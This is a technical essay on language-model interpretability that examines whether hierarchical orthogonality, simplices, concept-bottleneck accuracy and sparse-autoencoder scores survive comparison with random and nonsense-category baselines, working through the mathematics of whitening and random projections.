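In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the original code with the same settings on two new collections of words. One grouped emotion words under joy, sadness and four other emotions. The other had five categories of about 100 unrelated things each, so that "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine" shared a category. They also replaced Gemma's unembeddings with a random matrix. In each case, the plots showed the same right angles as the animal plots, the same simplices, or both.

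The results for emotion words seemed especially damaging to the claim, because joy words clustered around zero on a sadness axis. Golechha and colleagues argued that opposites should have negative positions on each other's axes, and that a transformation that makes opposites look perpendicular is a poor tool for studying models.

Park replied that the plot used only the vectors for sadness and for all emotions, so it contained no estimate of the joy vector. Park estimated the joy and sadness vectors from the critics' word lists and found a cosine of 0.22 between them. The cosine between sadness and sadness minus joy was 0.68, so those two vectors are far from perpendicular.

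The cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness in Gemma's whitened unembeddings is ten standard deviations above zero for random directions in 2,048 dimensions, so the two are neither opposite nor unrelated. The theory predicts a positive cosine for two classes that share a parent, because both vectors contain the vector for emotion. A positive cosine also makes sense for a model that predicts words, since a text like "she was overcome with" makes words for both joy and sadness more likely. The correction does not help with the nonsense categories or the untrained matrix, though, which have no shared meaning.

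A reader commenting on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* identified one reason the plots look alike. The mammal words are also among the animal words, so they help determine both the mammal and animal vectors and lie far along both. The same is true of any random category and the larger collection that contains it. The reader also noticed that the plotting code builds the second axis by subtracting from the mammal vector its component along the animal vector, which makes the axes perpendicular whatever the angle between the class vectors.

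### What whitening guarantees

Golechha and colleagues attribute the right angles mainly to whitening. They begin with a model that has at least as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening can make all the token vectors in such a model perpendicular, regardless of what the model learned. In their example, the vocabulary is the letters a to f. The letters a, b and c are "bleggs", the others are "rubes", and a is also a "lant".

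Suppose each letter's vector has length 1. The blegg vector is then (a + b + c)/3, because its inner product with each blegg is 1/3, which is also its squared length. The lant vector is a. The inner product of lant minus blegg with blegg is

(2a − b − c)/3 · (a + b + c)/3 = (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0.

The predicted right angle therefore holds exactly for categories that mean nothing, and it would hold just as well for any other grouping of the six letters. (Strictly, subtracting the mean leaves the six vectors with pairwise cosines of −1/5, but the theory permits a change of origin that restores the right angles.)

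Gemma has 125 tokens for every dimension, so whitening cannot make them all perpendicular. We can work out what it does guarantee. Suppose all n whitened tokens have the same length, √d. Every direction has variance 1, so the squared inner products of one token g with all n tokens add up to n times the squared length of g, or nd. Dividing by d² turns these into squared cosines, which add up to n/d. The cosine of g with itself contributes 1, so the squared cosines with all the other tokens add up to

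n/d − 1.

After whitening, the squared cosines between a Gemma token and the other 255,999 tokens sum to 124 on average. A typical cosine is therefore 0.022, the same as for random vectors in 2,048 dimensions. Whitening produces this value for any set of unembeddings, trained or not, so the average angle between tokens doesn't reflect anything the model has learned.

But a total of 124 still allows some tokens to be similar. A token could have a cosine of 0.5 with almost 500 others, for example, and be nearly perpendicular to most of the vocabulary. In the six-letter model, n/d − 1 is 0, so no two tokens can be similar. The exact argument therefore doesn't settle what happens in Gemma. Golechha and colleagues agree that the theorem would not automatically hold for every made-up hierarchy in such a model, but they argue that it would hold approximately, with errors that shrink as the dimension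 grows, because random vectors are nearly perpendicular.

### Words left out of the estimate

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the revised paper has several. One tests whether class vectors exist at all. Park and colleagues estimated each vector from 70% of the words in the class, then measured where the other 30% fell along it, on a scale where 0 is the origin and 1 is the tip of the vector. The training words average 1 by construction. For most noun classes, the held-out words were also close to 1 and random words were close to 0. When Park and colleagues shuffled the unembeddings among the tokens, the held-out words dropped to about 0.

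High-dimensional geometry predicts the shuffled result but not the real one, so the real words of a class must have something in common.

What they have in common may still be a small part of each word. Suppose the members of a class share a component that accounts for a fraction ρ of each token's squared length, and the rest is unrelated across tokens. If the class vector is the plain average of n training words, held-out words lie on average at

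ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With ρ = 0.1 and 70 training words, this is 0.89. Held-out words can therefore lie near the tip of the animal vector even if 90% of each word's squared length is unrelated to animals.

Including several forms of each word makes the test easier than it looks. If "dog" is in the training set and "Dogs" is in the test set, the test word isn't really new. Suppose a class has 25 unrelated nouns in four forms each, and two forms of the same noun have a cosine of 0.5. With a random 70/30 split, a held-out form has about two related forms in the training set, and the average held-out position is about 0.5 instead of 0. The shuffled baseline doesn't show this effect, because shuffling gives the four forms unrelated vectors. Related forms alone would not bring the positions close to 1 in this example, but keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the split would make the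 comparison cleaner.

Shuffling over the entire vocabulary also removes more than the meaning of the class. Gemma's tokens include word fragments, computer code and words from many languages, so any group of English nouns probably shares something that most other tokens lack. Held-out nouns from a nonsense category might therefore also lie well above 0. Shuffling the embeddings only among English nouns would show how much of the result depends on the words being mammals and how much on their being English nouns.

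The comparison between classes is more convincing on this point. Park and colleagues computed the cosine between every two class vectors and found that it followed their distance in the WordNet hierarchy. Siblings such as mammal and bird had similar vectors. The theory predicts this because both vectors contain the animal vector. If the animal vector accounts for half the squared length of each, their cosine is 0.5.

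After shuffling, the similarity between siblings disappeared. Only classes in a direct line of descent, such as animal and mammal, still had similar vectors, because one set of words contains the other. If siblings had been similar only because some words belong to both classes, their similarity would have survived the shuffle. A component common to all English nouns would not explain the similarity between siblings either, since it would raise the cosines of distant classes too. That similarity is therefore the paper's best geometric evidence that the arrangement of the vectors reflects meaning.

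### Right angles from nested sets of words

The central prediction is that a parent's vector is perpendicular to the child's vector minus the parent's. Across the WordNet classes, the cosine between the two was close to 0. When Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a randomly chosen class, the cosine moved far from 0. They took this as a sign that high dimension alone does not explain the right angles.

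That control is weaker than it seems, because the parent appears in the difference with a minus sign. Suppose the parent p and the child c are unrelated vectors of length 1, so that they are perpendicular. Then (c − p)·p = −1, and c − p has length √2, which gives a cosine of

−1/√2 = −0.71.

In high dimensions, a random parent should therefore give a value far from 0. The control shows that the parent and child must be related in some way, but not that they must be related in meaning. It also reveals a gap in the critics' argument, because nearly perpendicular class vectors would violate the prediction rather than satisfy it.

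The prediction still holds for made-up hierarchies because the parent class contains all the child's words. Park and colleagues give the example of a child class {dog, sandwich, running} inside a parent class that also contains "France", "scientist" and "diamond". A simple model shows the effect. A parent has N tokens, and a child has M of those tokens. The tokens are random whitened vectors, which are nearly perpendicular and have squared lengths close to d, and each class vector is the plain average of its tokens.

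1. The squared length of the parent's average is d/N.
2. In the inner product of the child's average with the parent's, each of the M child tokens meets itself once. This contributes M × d/(MN), or d/N, and all the other terms are close to 0.
3. The inner product of child minus parent with parent is therefore d/N − d/N = 0.

As this derivation predicts, when Park and colleagues used all the words in each class, the cosines for the shuffled unembeddings were about as close to 0 as the real ones. The right angles in the full data are therefore not evidence that Gemma encodes a hierarchy of meanings. The paper's control confirms the critics' experiments with nonsense categories and untrained unembeddings on this point.

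To break the nesting, Park and colleagues then drew 70% of the words in each class, with a separate draw for the parent and the child. Some of the child's sampled words were now missing from the parent's sample. We can extend the derivation to this case. If each sample contains a fraction f of its class, the squared length of the parent's average rises to d/(fN), because it averages fewer tokens. The inner product of the two averages stays at about d/N. The difference is now negative, and dividing by the lengths gives

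cosine ≈ −(1 − f) / √(r + 1 − 2f),

where r is the number of parent tokens for each child token in the full classes. With f = 0.7, the cosine is −0.24 if the parent class is twice as large as the child class and −0.14 if it is five times as large. With f = 1, it returns to 0.

In the experiment, the cosines for shuffled unembeddings fell to about −0.2, far outside the usual range for random directions, while those for the real unembeddings stayed close to 0. The formula gives the sign and rough size of the shuffled values but not their exact values, because the discriminant estimator differs from a plain average. The results for mammal minus animal and dog minus mammal followed the same pattern. For these differences, three unrelated vectors of equal length would give a cosine of −0.5, and nested random sets would give 0 unless separate sampling broke the nesting.

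Park and colleagues conclude that the orthogonality reflects the semantic hierarchy, because neither high dimension nor nested sets can explain why it persists under the separate sampling. They are right that random vectors do not reproduce this result, but something simpler than a hierarchy could distinguish the real vectors from random ones.

### Whether a right angle is the default

The shuffled cosines are negative because of sampling error in the parent's average. This error has a large effect when the average contains nothing else, and a much smaller one when all the parent's words share a component. Suppose a parent class has 100 words, and a shared component accounts for 10% of each word's squared length. Fifty of these words form a child class and share an additional, perpendicular component that accounts for 5%. With a separate 70% sample for each class, the expected cosine between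 the parent vector and the difference vector (child minus parent) is about −0.04, which would look close to 0 in a plot.

Now suppose the parent is 100 unrelated English nouns and the child is a random half of them. The child has no component of its own, but all the nouns share a component because they are English nouns, and it makes up 10% of their squared length. The expected cosine is then −0.08, a third of the value for shuffled vectors, even though the hierarchy is meaningless.

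| Plain averages of whitened tokens | Cosine of parent with child minus parent |
|---|---|
| Unrelated parent and child of equal length | −0.71 |
| Nested random sets, all tokens | 0 |
| Nested random sets, separate 70% samples, parent twice the size of the child | −0.24 |
| Nested random sets, separate 70% samples, parent five times the size of the child | −0.14 |
| Random half of 100 nouns with a shared component, separate 70% samples | −0.08 |
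| Meaningful half of 100 words with a shared component, separate 70% samples | −0.04 |

The 10% and 5% shares are only illustrations, but they show which experiment is missing. A researcher could build nonsense hierarchies from real nouns, as Golechha and colleagues did, and then sample the parent and child separately, as Park and colleagues did. If the nonsense hierarchies also gave cosines near 0, the sampling test would be detecting a shared component rather than a hierarchy.

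If a parent concept's words share a component, the average of a child's words consists of that component plus whatever distinguishes the child. In 2,048 dimensions, we can expect these two parts to be almost perpendicular unless something in the data aligns them. The model learns the component that animal words share, and the right angle then follows from the high dimension.

Two features of the analysis favor orthogonality. If the child concepts divide the parent's words among themselves and the vectors are plain averages, the differences between each child and the parent, weighted by the children's sizes, add up to zero. The weighted inner products of these differences with the parent therefore also add up to zero, whatever the embeddings are, although individual products can be positive or negative. The discriminant estimator also favors a parent direction along which the parent's words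 vary little. For animals, that variation includes the differences between mammals and birds, so the estimator tends to produce an animal direction perpendicular to them.

The prediction could still have failed if mammals lay much further along the animal direction than fish. Mammal minus animal would then have a positive cosine with animal, and fish minus animal would have a negative one. Cosines close to 0 for most classes suggest that, in the model, mammals and fish lie about equally far along the estimated animal direction. This is a real finding, but a more modest one than finding a special code for hierarchies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) found the same pattern of right angles even in embeddings that contain only word co-occurrence statistics.

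The result also depends on whitening. When Park and colleagues centred the unembeddings but did not whiten them, the cosines moved away from 0. They think angles should be measured in the whitened space, while the critics think whitening produces the right angles. Both views predict this result, so we can't use the experiment to decide between them. Training doesn't determine the angles between unembeddings, so a claim that a hierarchy is orthogonal has to be about one chosen inner product.

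*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each vector from a few learned directions, with a built-in hierarchy of features. It reports that the features had no coherent meaning when the researchers skipped whitening. This is some evidence that whitening is a useful preparation step, but it doesn't test whether parents and refinements are perpendicular.

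Whitening the unembeddings is only possible at the model's last layer, and Park and colleagues leave the internal layers as an open question. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studied these layers by training a linear transformation to capture hierarchical relations in one domain, such as locations, and testing it on others. Information about hierarchy was concentrated in a few dimensions, which differed between domains but had similar internal structure.

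### Why almost any few points form a simplex

A simplex is the simplest figure with a given number of corners, such as a triangle for three or a tetrahedron for four. The abstract of the 2024 workshop version of *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* stated that simple categorical concepts are represented as simplices. The final version uses the broader term "polytopes", which includes simplices, and leaves simplices to a proposition in the appendix. According to that proposition, the vectors for k categories form a simplex if a model can assign the categories any combination of probabilities. For example, the vectors for three such categories cannot lie on one line, because the model could not then raise the probability of one category without changing the relative odds of the other two.

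Any k points form a simplex unless one of them lies in the flat space through the others. Three points fail to form one only if they are on a line, and four only if they are in a plane. In 2,048 dimensions, up to 2,049 random points form a simplex with probability 1. The vectors for mammal, bird and fish were therefore almost certain to form a simplex, as are the vectors for three random lists of words.

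The more general claim about polytopes is even harder to refute. Park and colleagues define the polytope of a categorical concept as the convex hull of its class vectors (the set of all their weighted averages), and every set of vectors has a convex hull.

Golechha and colleagues add that another random vector will almost never fall inside the hull. In high dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate a new random vector from the hull's corners, and a vector separated this way cannot be a weighted average of them. The hull would need an enormous number of categories before it was likely to contain a new vector.

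The averages of three groups of 100 random whitened tokens are nearly perpendicular and almost equal in length, so even random categories form a nearly equilateral triangle. Projecting the same tokens onto the triangle's plane will show three separate clusters, for the same reason that two random groups separate along their difference of means.

The size of the simplex is more informative than its shape. The average of 100 random whitened tokens has a length of about 4.5, but this rises to about 15 if the tokens share a component that accounts for 10% of their squared length. One reader who repeated the experiment with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary also got simplices, so finding a simplex is not evidence for Park and colleagues' theory. The random points lay closer to the centre than those for animals. But size also depends on the number of words, so the better test is whether held-out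 words gather at the corner of their own category. The theory predicts that tokens gather at the corners, and Park and colleagues' test with held-out words supports a version of this prediction for one class at a time.

### Changes in the model's output

Park and colleagues also intervened on the context embedding by adding the difference between the vectors for two parent classes, such as animal minus plant, scaled to length 1. They then measured the change in the log-odds between words from the two parents, and between words from two children of one parent. The table gives means and standard deviations over pairs of words.

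| Contrast added | Change between the parents | Children compared | Change between the children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | Mammal and reptile | −0.1 ± 1.2 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | Crystal and food | 0.4 ± 1.5 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | Athlete and player | −0.2 ± 1.1 |

A change of 5.1 in log-odds multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170, while the odds of a reptile against a mammal hardly change on average. Park and colleagues note that the change in log-odds is the inner product of the added vector with the difference between two unembeddings. It is the same for every text, and anyone with the vectors can compute it without running the model. The table therefore shows only where the words lie along the parent contrast, and gives no independent evidence that the model uses that contrast.

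The positions need a baseline because Park and colleagues estimated these vectors from all the words in each class, including those in the table. The formula for the gap between random groups gives a change of 6.4 for two random classes of 100 whitened tokens each, and 9.1 for classes of 50, the minimum size. The change between two children of one random parent would average 0, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so meaningless classes would also produce the near-zero changes in the last column.

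The change of 14.4 for scientists and contestants is too large for random classes of any size in the study, at least if their tokens have typical lengths. The change of 9.8 for fluids and solids is slightly above the maximum for random classes. The change of 5.1 for plants and animals is what two random classes of about 156 tokens would give, so it is weak evidence without a shuffled baseline for classes of the same sizes. Repeating the calculation on held-out words would be a simpler check than the shuffled baseline.

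## Findings that random controls reproduce

Nonsense categories and untrained unembeddings reproduced the right angles that Park and colleagues had attributed to hierarchies of meaning. Random controls have also come close to matching learned components in concept-bottleneck classifiers and sparse autoencoders. The implications of such a match depend on which part of the experiment the researchers randomised.

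- Random directions in a trained network test whether the choice of directions matters. If they score as well as the learned ones, the score is no evidence for the learned directions, but the network may still represent the concept.
- Learned directions in an untrained network test whether training produced the structure. If the scores match those for a trained network, the structure may come from the input, or the method may find structure in almost anything.
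- Random labels on a trained network's embeddings, as in the earlier coin-toss example, test whether the labels are related to the embeddings at all.

### What a random projection keeps

A single random direction hardly separates two classes, but several hundred together can. Suppose we replace a d-dimensional embedding h with Ph, its inner products with K random directions, where P is a K × d matrix of independent normal entries with variance 1/K. The squared length of Ph is an average of K independent terms, each with mean |h|², so its relative standard deviation is √(2/K), or 6% for K = 512. The same is true of the difference between two embeddings, so the projection roughly preserves the distance between them.

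The projection also approximately preserves inner products. If w and h have length 1, (Pw)·(Ph) equals w·h on average, with a standard deviation of about 1/√K. A linear classifier with weights w therefore has a counterpart with weights Pw in the projected space. For w·h = 0.2 and K = 512, the error would have to exceed four standard deviations to change the sign.

In the earlier example, the means of the two classes are 6s apart in 2,048 dimensions, with spread s in every direction. Each random direction captures on average 1/2,048 of the squared distance between the means, so K perpendicular ones capture K/2,048 of it, and separation grows with K. The table gives the accuracy of the best linear classifier that uses only the projection onto those K directions.

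| Random directions K | Gap between the classes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13s | 53% |
| 32 | 0.75s | 65% |
| 128 | 1.5s | 77% |
| 512 | 3s | 93% |
| 2,048 | 6s | 99.9% |

Fewer directions are enough if the embeddings occupy only part of the space. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the case where all embeddings lie in an m-dimensional subspace. The K inner products then give K linear equations in m unknowns. If K is at least m, these equations determine the embedding exactly, with probability 1. A classifier trained on the random scores can then undo the projection and apply whatever rule worked on the original embeddings.

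An extension of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma applies to embeddings on a curved surface. The number of projections needed to preserve distances grows in proportion to the surface's intrinsic dimension, but only logarithmically with d. The guarantee is weaker in practice because recovering points on a curved surface may require a non-linear classifier.

### Random concepts in image classifiers

A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that first scores an image on a list of concepts, such as "yellow belly", then predicts the class from those scores alone. Its designers intend the scores to explain the prediction. The post-hoc version keeps a trained network fixed and scores each concept by how far the image's embedding lies along that concept's direction.

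Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concept directions with random ones and trained only the final classifier. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they used embeddings from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. As the number of random directions grew, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Models with directions for real concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random directions.

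The error in reconstructing the original embeddings from the random scores also fell as the number of directions grew, as the projection argument implies. The random scores encode the embedding in another form, and the final classifier learns to decode it. If d-dimensional embeddings varied equally in every direction, K random scores would leave a fraction 1 − K/d of the variance unexplained. When the variance is uneven, the scores leave less unexplained, so a modest number of them can be enough.

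This result undermines classification accuracy as a measure of concept directions, but not the directions themselves. Schmalwasser and colleagues did not test whether the random scores could identify yellow bellies, and a random direction would almost certainly fail that test. The random scores allow accurate classification only because the trained CLIP embeddings already separate the classes.

A further experiment shows how much the final classifier can compensate for concept scores with the wrong meaning. It used Elements, a set of synthetic images in which each object has a known shape, colour and texture. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained concept directions on labels and images of varying quality. They then predicted the class either by training a final classifier on the concept scores, as usual, or by applying the true rule that links concepts to classes, which can't adapt to scores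 with the wrong meaning. Guessing among the 36 classes would be right about 3% of the time.

| Training of the concept directions | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels with 25% random errors, images from the task | 98% | 100% | 98% |
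| Labels from CLIP, images from the task | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from the object detector Grounding DINO, images from the task | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was almost perfect in every row, even where the scores barely matched the concepts. The 85% concept accuracy in the last row is misleading too. Most concepts are absent from any one image, so scores that nearly always indicated absence would often be right. Grounding DINO did struggle to detect the concepts in these simple drawings.

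Random label errors did little harm because they were unrelated to the embeddings and mostly cancelled out in training. Yet the directions learned from those labels had an average cosine of only 0.02 with the reference directions for the same concepts. A direction may therefore still measure its concept when its cosine with the reference direction is at the random level. Yao and colleagues' distinction between offsets and probes implies why: the probe weights that best measure an attribute can point in a very different direction from the offset, which is the difference the attribute makes.

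### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each embedding from a few vectors in a large dictionary. Its encoder computes which dictionary entries, called latents, are active and how strongly. The decoder holds the vectors themselves, which researchers often interpret as concept directions.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether high scores for these networks depend on what they learn. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and compared them with three restricted versions:

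- a frozen decoder, whose dictionary vectors stay at their random starting values while the encoder learns;
- a frozen encoder, whose reading directions stay random while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose vectors can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

They measured how much of the activations' variance each version explained and ran three tests that researchers use as evidence that latents are meaningful. For interpretability, one language model described a latent from passages that activated it, and another used the description to predict whether the latent would be active in 100 other passages. For probing, a classifier predicted an attribute such as sentiment from the single most relevant latent. For editing, they tried to change one attribute without changing others, for example by copying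 latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to change the country the model associates with Paris but not the language. The editing score averages success at making the intended change and at leaving other attributes unchanged.

The table gives results for one common design, BatchTopK, with an average of 160 active latents.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
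| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder, uniformly random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On interpretability, where guessing would score 0.50, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen version 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, citing baseline scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline in the table matches the trained version on both.

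The trained autoencoders also did better in the statistical tests than "match" implies. Across two designs, two layers of Gemma and one layer of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained version was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing. It also explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons on that measure. Each comparison used three training runs per version, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that two versions are equal.

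### Which part is random

Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The frozen-decoder version has a fully trained encoder, so its probing score of 0.69 doesn't come from random reading directions. The frozen-encoder version is the proper random baseline for these tests, and it does clearly worse. Its probing score of 0.64 is about 60% as far above chance as the trained version's, and only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

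The size of the dictionary raises even this baseline. The probe uses the most relevant of 73,728 latents, and the best of that many random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with any given direction. If two class means are 6 standard deviations apart and the spread is equal in every direction, this cosine produces a gap of 0.56 standard deviations and an accuracy of 0.61. That is close to the 0.64 that Korznikov and colleagues observed, although real activations are uneven and real concepts differ in strength. Probing scores for large dictionaries should therefore be compared with the best of equally many random directions, rather than with 0.50.

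A good random latent can still predict the attribute on new text because it has a small but real overlap with a difference that the language model represents. So the control shows the benefit of searching a large dictionary, but its result also depends on the attribute being linearly readable.

The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than its name suggests. A unit vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction has a perpendicular component of length 0.6, and training can set that component's direction. The vector can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with a concept direction perpendicular to its starting direction. In 2,304 dimensions, that is 29 standard deviations above the mean cosine between random vectors.

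Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within reach of any soft-frozen vector is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. This rules out exact alignment with arbitrary features, but not learning a large component of them. When the researchers raised the required cosine from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and then 0.68. It was 0.56 with a completely frozen, uniformly random decoder, so even a small learned component seems to matter for editing.

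The editing metric also gives about 0.50 to an edit that changes nothing, because such an edit gets full credit for leaving everything else alone and none for the intended change. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen version failed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.50 on its probes. Its editing score was still 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. The difference is small because the trained autoencoder barely succeeds at editing in that layer, so it is weak evidence about the quality of random directions.

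These results undermine the metrics more than the autoencoders, and Korznikov and colleagues also present them as a critique of evaluation rather than a verdict on the method. Reconstruction is the least specific test, since a dictionary of random vectors explains over half the variance. The other tests do distinguish trained autoencoders from suitable random baselines, but by less than one would expect from the raw scores.

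### Recovering features that are known in advance

The stronger evidence against the autoencoders themselves comes from artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct dictionary size and number of active features. A feature counted as recovered if one of the autoencoder's decoder vectors had a cosine above 0.8 with it. This threshold is demanding, because the nearest of 3,200 random vectors would typically have a cosine of about 0.35 with the feature.

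When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features (BatchTopK recovered three). The fourth, TopK, which allows the same number of active latents for every data point, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

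The true directions exist here by construction, so a failure to find them counts against the method. Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that a method has found them, because many different dictionaries can rebuild the same data. But not every sparse autoencoder failed, since TopK succeeded when features were equally common. Its advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions again scored close to the fully trained one.

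Korznikov and colleagues argue that real data would be harder still, because real features are correlated. But their artificial data is in one way harder than a language model's activations. If every active feature has strength 1, the interference from 20 active features in 100 dimensions has a standard deviation of √(20/100), or 0.45. About 40 inactive features would then score above 1, the typical score of an active one, so an encoder that used the true directions as its weights would mistake them for active features. With 160 active features out of 73,728 in 2,304 dimensions, the same calculation gives only about five such errors. The 7% to 9% recovery rate therefore can't be carried over to Gemma.

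SynthSAEBench, a separate benchmark with correlated features, gave the same ranking. With 20 active latents, the four designs explained 77% to 90% of the variance. The mean cosine similarity between a true feature and the nearest decoder vector was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

### Learned directions in untrained networks

Random weights can also replace the language model instead of the autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), whose paper is titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, for the finding that sparse autoencoders find features even in transformers that have learned nothing. (A transformer is the type of network behind most language models.)

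An untrained network's activations have structure because its input is real text. Each token starts with its own random vector, and in 2,048 dimensions these vectors are nearly perpendicular. If later layers preserve some of the token's vector, a linear classifier can identify the token. A sparse autoencoder can also find tokens easily, because exactly one token occupies each position and a few tokens account for much of any text. A latent that is active only on "Tuesday" would be easy to describe and get a high interpretability score, even though the network has learned nothing about days.

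Untrained attention layers can also preserve information about the surrounding text, because they mix the vectors of earlier tokens in roughly equal proportions. Suppose an embedding is the average of the random vectors of all the tokens so far. This average is Ex, where x lists each token's share of the text and E is a matrix with one random column per vocabulary token. Ex is a random projection of the token frequencies, so it roughly preserves the distances between texts, as measured by those frequencies. In 2,048 dimensions, the typical error in a squared distance is about 3%. Real layers are non-linear and distort these distances, but texts with similar words still tend to receive similar embeddings.

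A probe for French could succeed on an untrained network, even on new sentences, because French sentences share common words such as "le" and "de". Held-out testing would not reveal that training was unnecessary, since the probe can read the language from the untrained network's embeddings. Comparison with an untrained network would show this.

The same mechanism can't produce a general direction for animals in single-word embeddings. An untrained network gives different words different vectors, but those for "cat" and "horse" are no more similar than those for "cat" and "Tuesday". A classifier trained on some animal words would therefore perform at chance on others. In Park and colleagues' experiment, held-out words lay close to the tip of their class vector, which is evidence that training produced something random weights would not.

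The finding that Korznikov and colleagues attribute to Heap and colleagues undermines using interpretable latents as evidence of learned computation. It doesn't show that the latents are meaningless, since a latent that detects a single token still describes the input correctly. It also doesn't show that trained and untrained networks have the same latents. Two autoencoders can have equal average scores even if one finds mostly individual words and the other finds categories, so a useful comparison would also measure how general the latents are.

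### Random nouns as a made-up concept

A list of unrelated words tests whether a result requires a shared meaning. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) included such a list in a benchmark for concepts with many members, such as animals, countries and days of the week. For each member, they generated 100 sentences ending in it, such as a description of the Great Pyramid's location ending in "Egypt". They recorded a language model's activation just before the final word and used ten methods to estimate a region of activation space for each concept.

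The control sentences have the same form as the animal sentences but end in nouns that form no natural category, such as "king", "rain", "door" and "bread". Their activations share whatever comes from completing a descriptive sentence with a noun. If a method could steer a model towards these random nouns as well as towards animals, its success with animals would not be evidence that the model represents animals as a category. This control therefore tests whether the model represents the concept, whereas random directions test only how researchers chose or scored the concept's direction.

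The control sentences, which use random nouns, are about as predictable as the sentences for real concepts. Gemma-3-1B's most likely next token was correct for 68% of the control sentences, compared with 40% for plants, 47% for animals and 78% for countries. In all four models tested, the figure for random nouns was within the range for the six real concepts. It would therefore be hard to attribute a weaker result for random nouns to sentences that give less information about the next word. But a stricter test would drop from the control set "bus" and "train", which are also in the vehicle set, and "bird", which names one of the animal categories.

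The benchmark also has a random-direction baseline. To test a representation, Appapogu and colleagues draw points from the estimated region, move the model's activations towards them while it answers general questions, and have another language model judge the output. Scores run from 0 to 2 and combine relevance to the concept, fluency, adherence to the question and the variety of members mentioned. The best methods estimate a centre, usually the mean activation for the concept, and a few directions around it. The baseline also starts from the mean activation but moves away from it in random directions.

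| Model | Learned centre, random directions | Best method with learned centre and directions | Single difference-of-means direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.39 | 1.59 | 1.04 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.63 | 1.45 | 1.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | 1.23 | 1.10 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.31 | 1.30 | 0.74 |

In Gemma-3-1B, random directions around the concept's centre worked nearly as well as learned ones, and better than a single learned direction. Appapogu and colleagues suggest that in this model the centre may matter at least as much as the directions. But the centre is estimated from real animal or country sentences, so the baseline doesn't reproduce the result from random vectors alone.

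The baseline's poor results in the other models may be partly due to the size of the random steps. A random step with the same spread along each of Llama's 4,096 axes is 16 times as long as one confined to 16 dimensions. Unless the spread is reduced, the samples end up far from normal activations. The baseline's fluency scores of 0.64 in Llama and 0.27 in Qwen suggest that it often damaged the text, which makes it a poor test of whether the learned directions are the right ones.

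The single direction was also at a disadvantage because the sampling procedure draws its multiplier from a normal distribution centred on zero, so about half of the samples point away from the concept. In Gemma-3-1B, random steps around a good centre could beat these samples even if the difference-of-means direction were perfectly accurate. The comparison is therefore evidence against this way of scoring single directions, but it gives little evidence about whether the model has a direction for animals.

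## Moving along or deleting a concept direction, compared with a random one

A probe can show that an activation contains information about gender, but the model may never use that information. To find out, researchers change the activation while the model is running and measure what happens afterwards. Steering adds a multiple c of a unit vector u to the activation h, which becomes h + cu. Ablation deletes a direction by projecting it out:

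h′ = h − (h·u)u.

The new activation has no component along u, and everything perpendicular to u stays the same. For both interventions, the usual baseline is the same operation with a random direction.

### Why random directions do so little

Let Δ be the difference between the mean activations of two classes. Deleting a unit direction u changes Δ to Δ − (Δ·u)u, which has squared length |Δ|²(1 − cos²θ), where θ is the angle between u and Δ. This removes all of Δ if u is parallel to it, but a random u in d dimensions removes only 1/d of the squared length on average. At d = 4,096, deleting even 100 perpendicular random directions would leave an average of 97.6% of the squared distance between the means.

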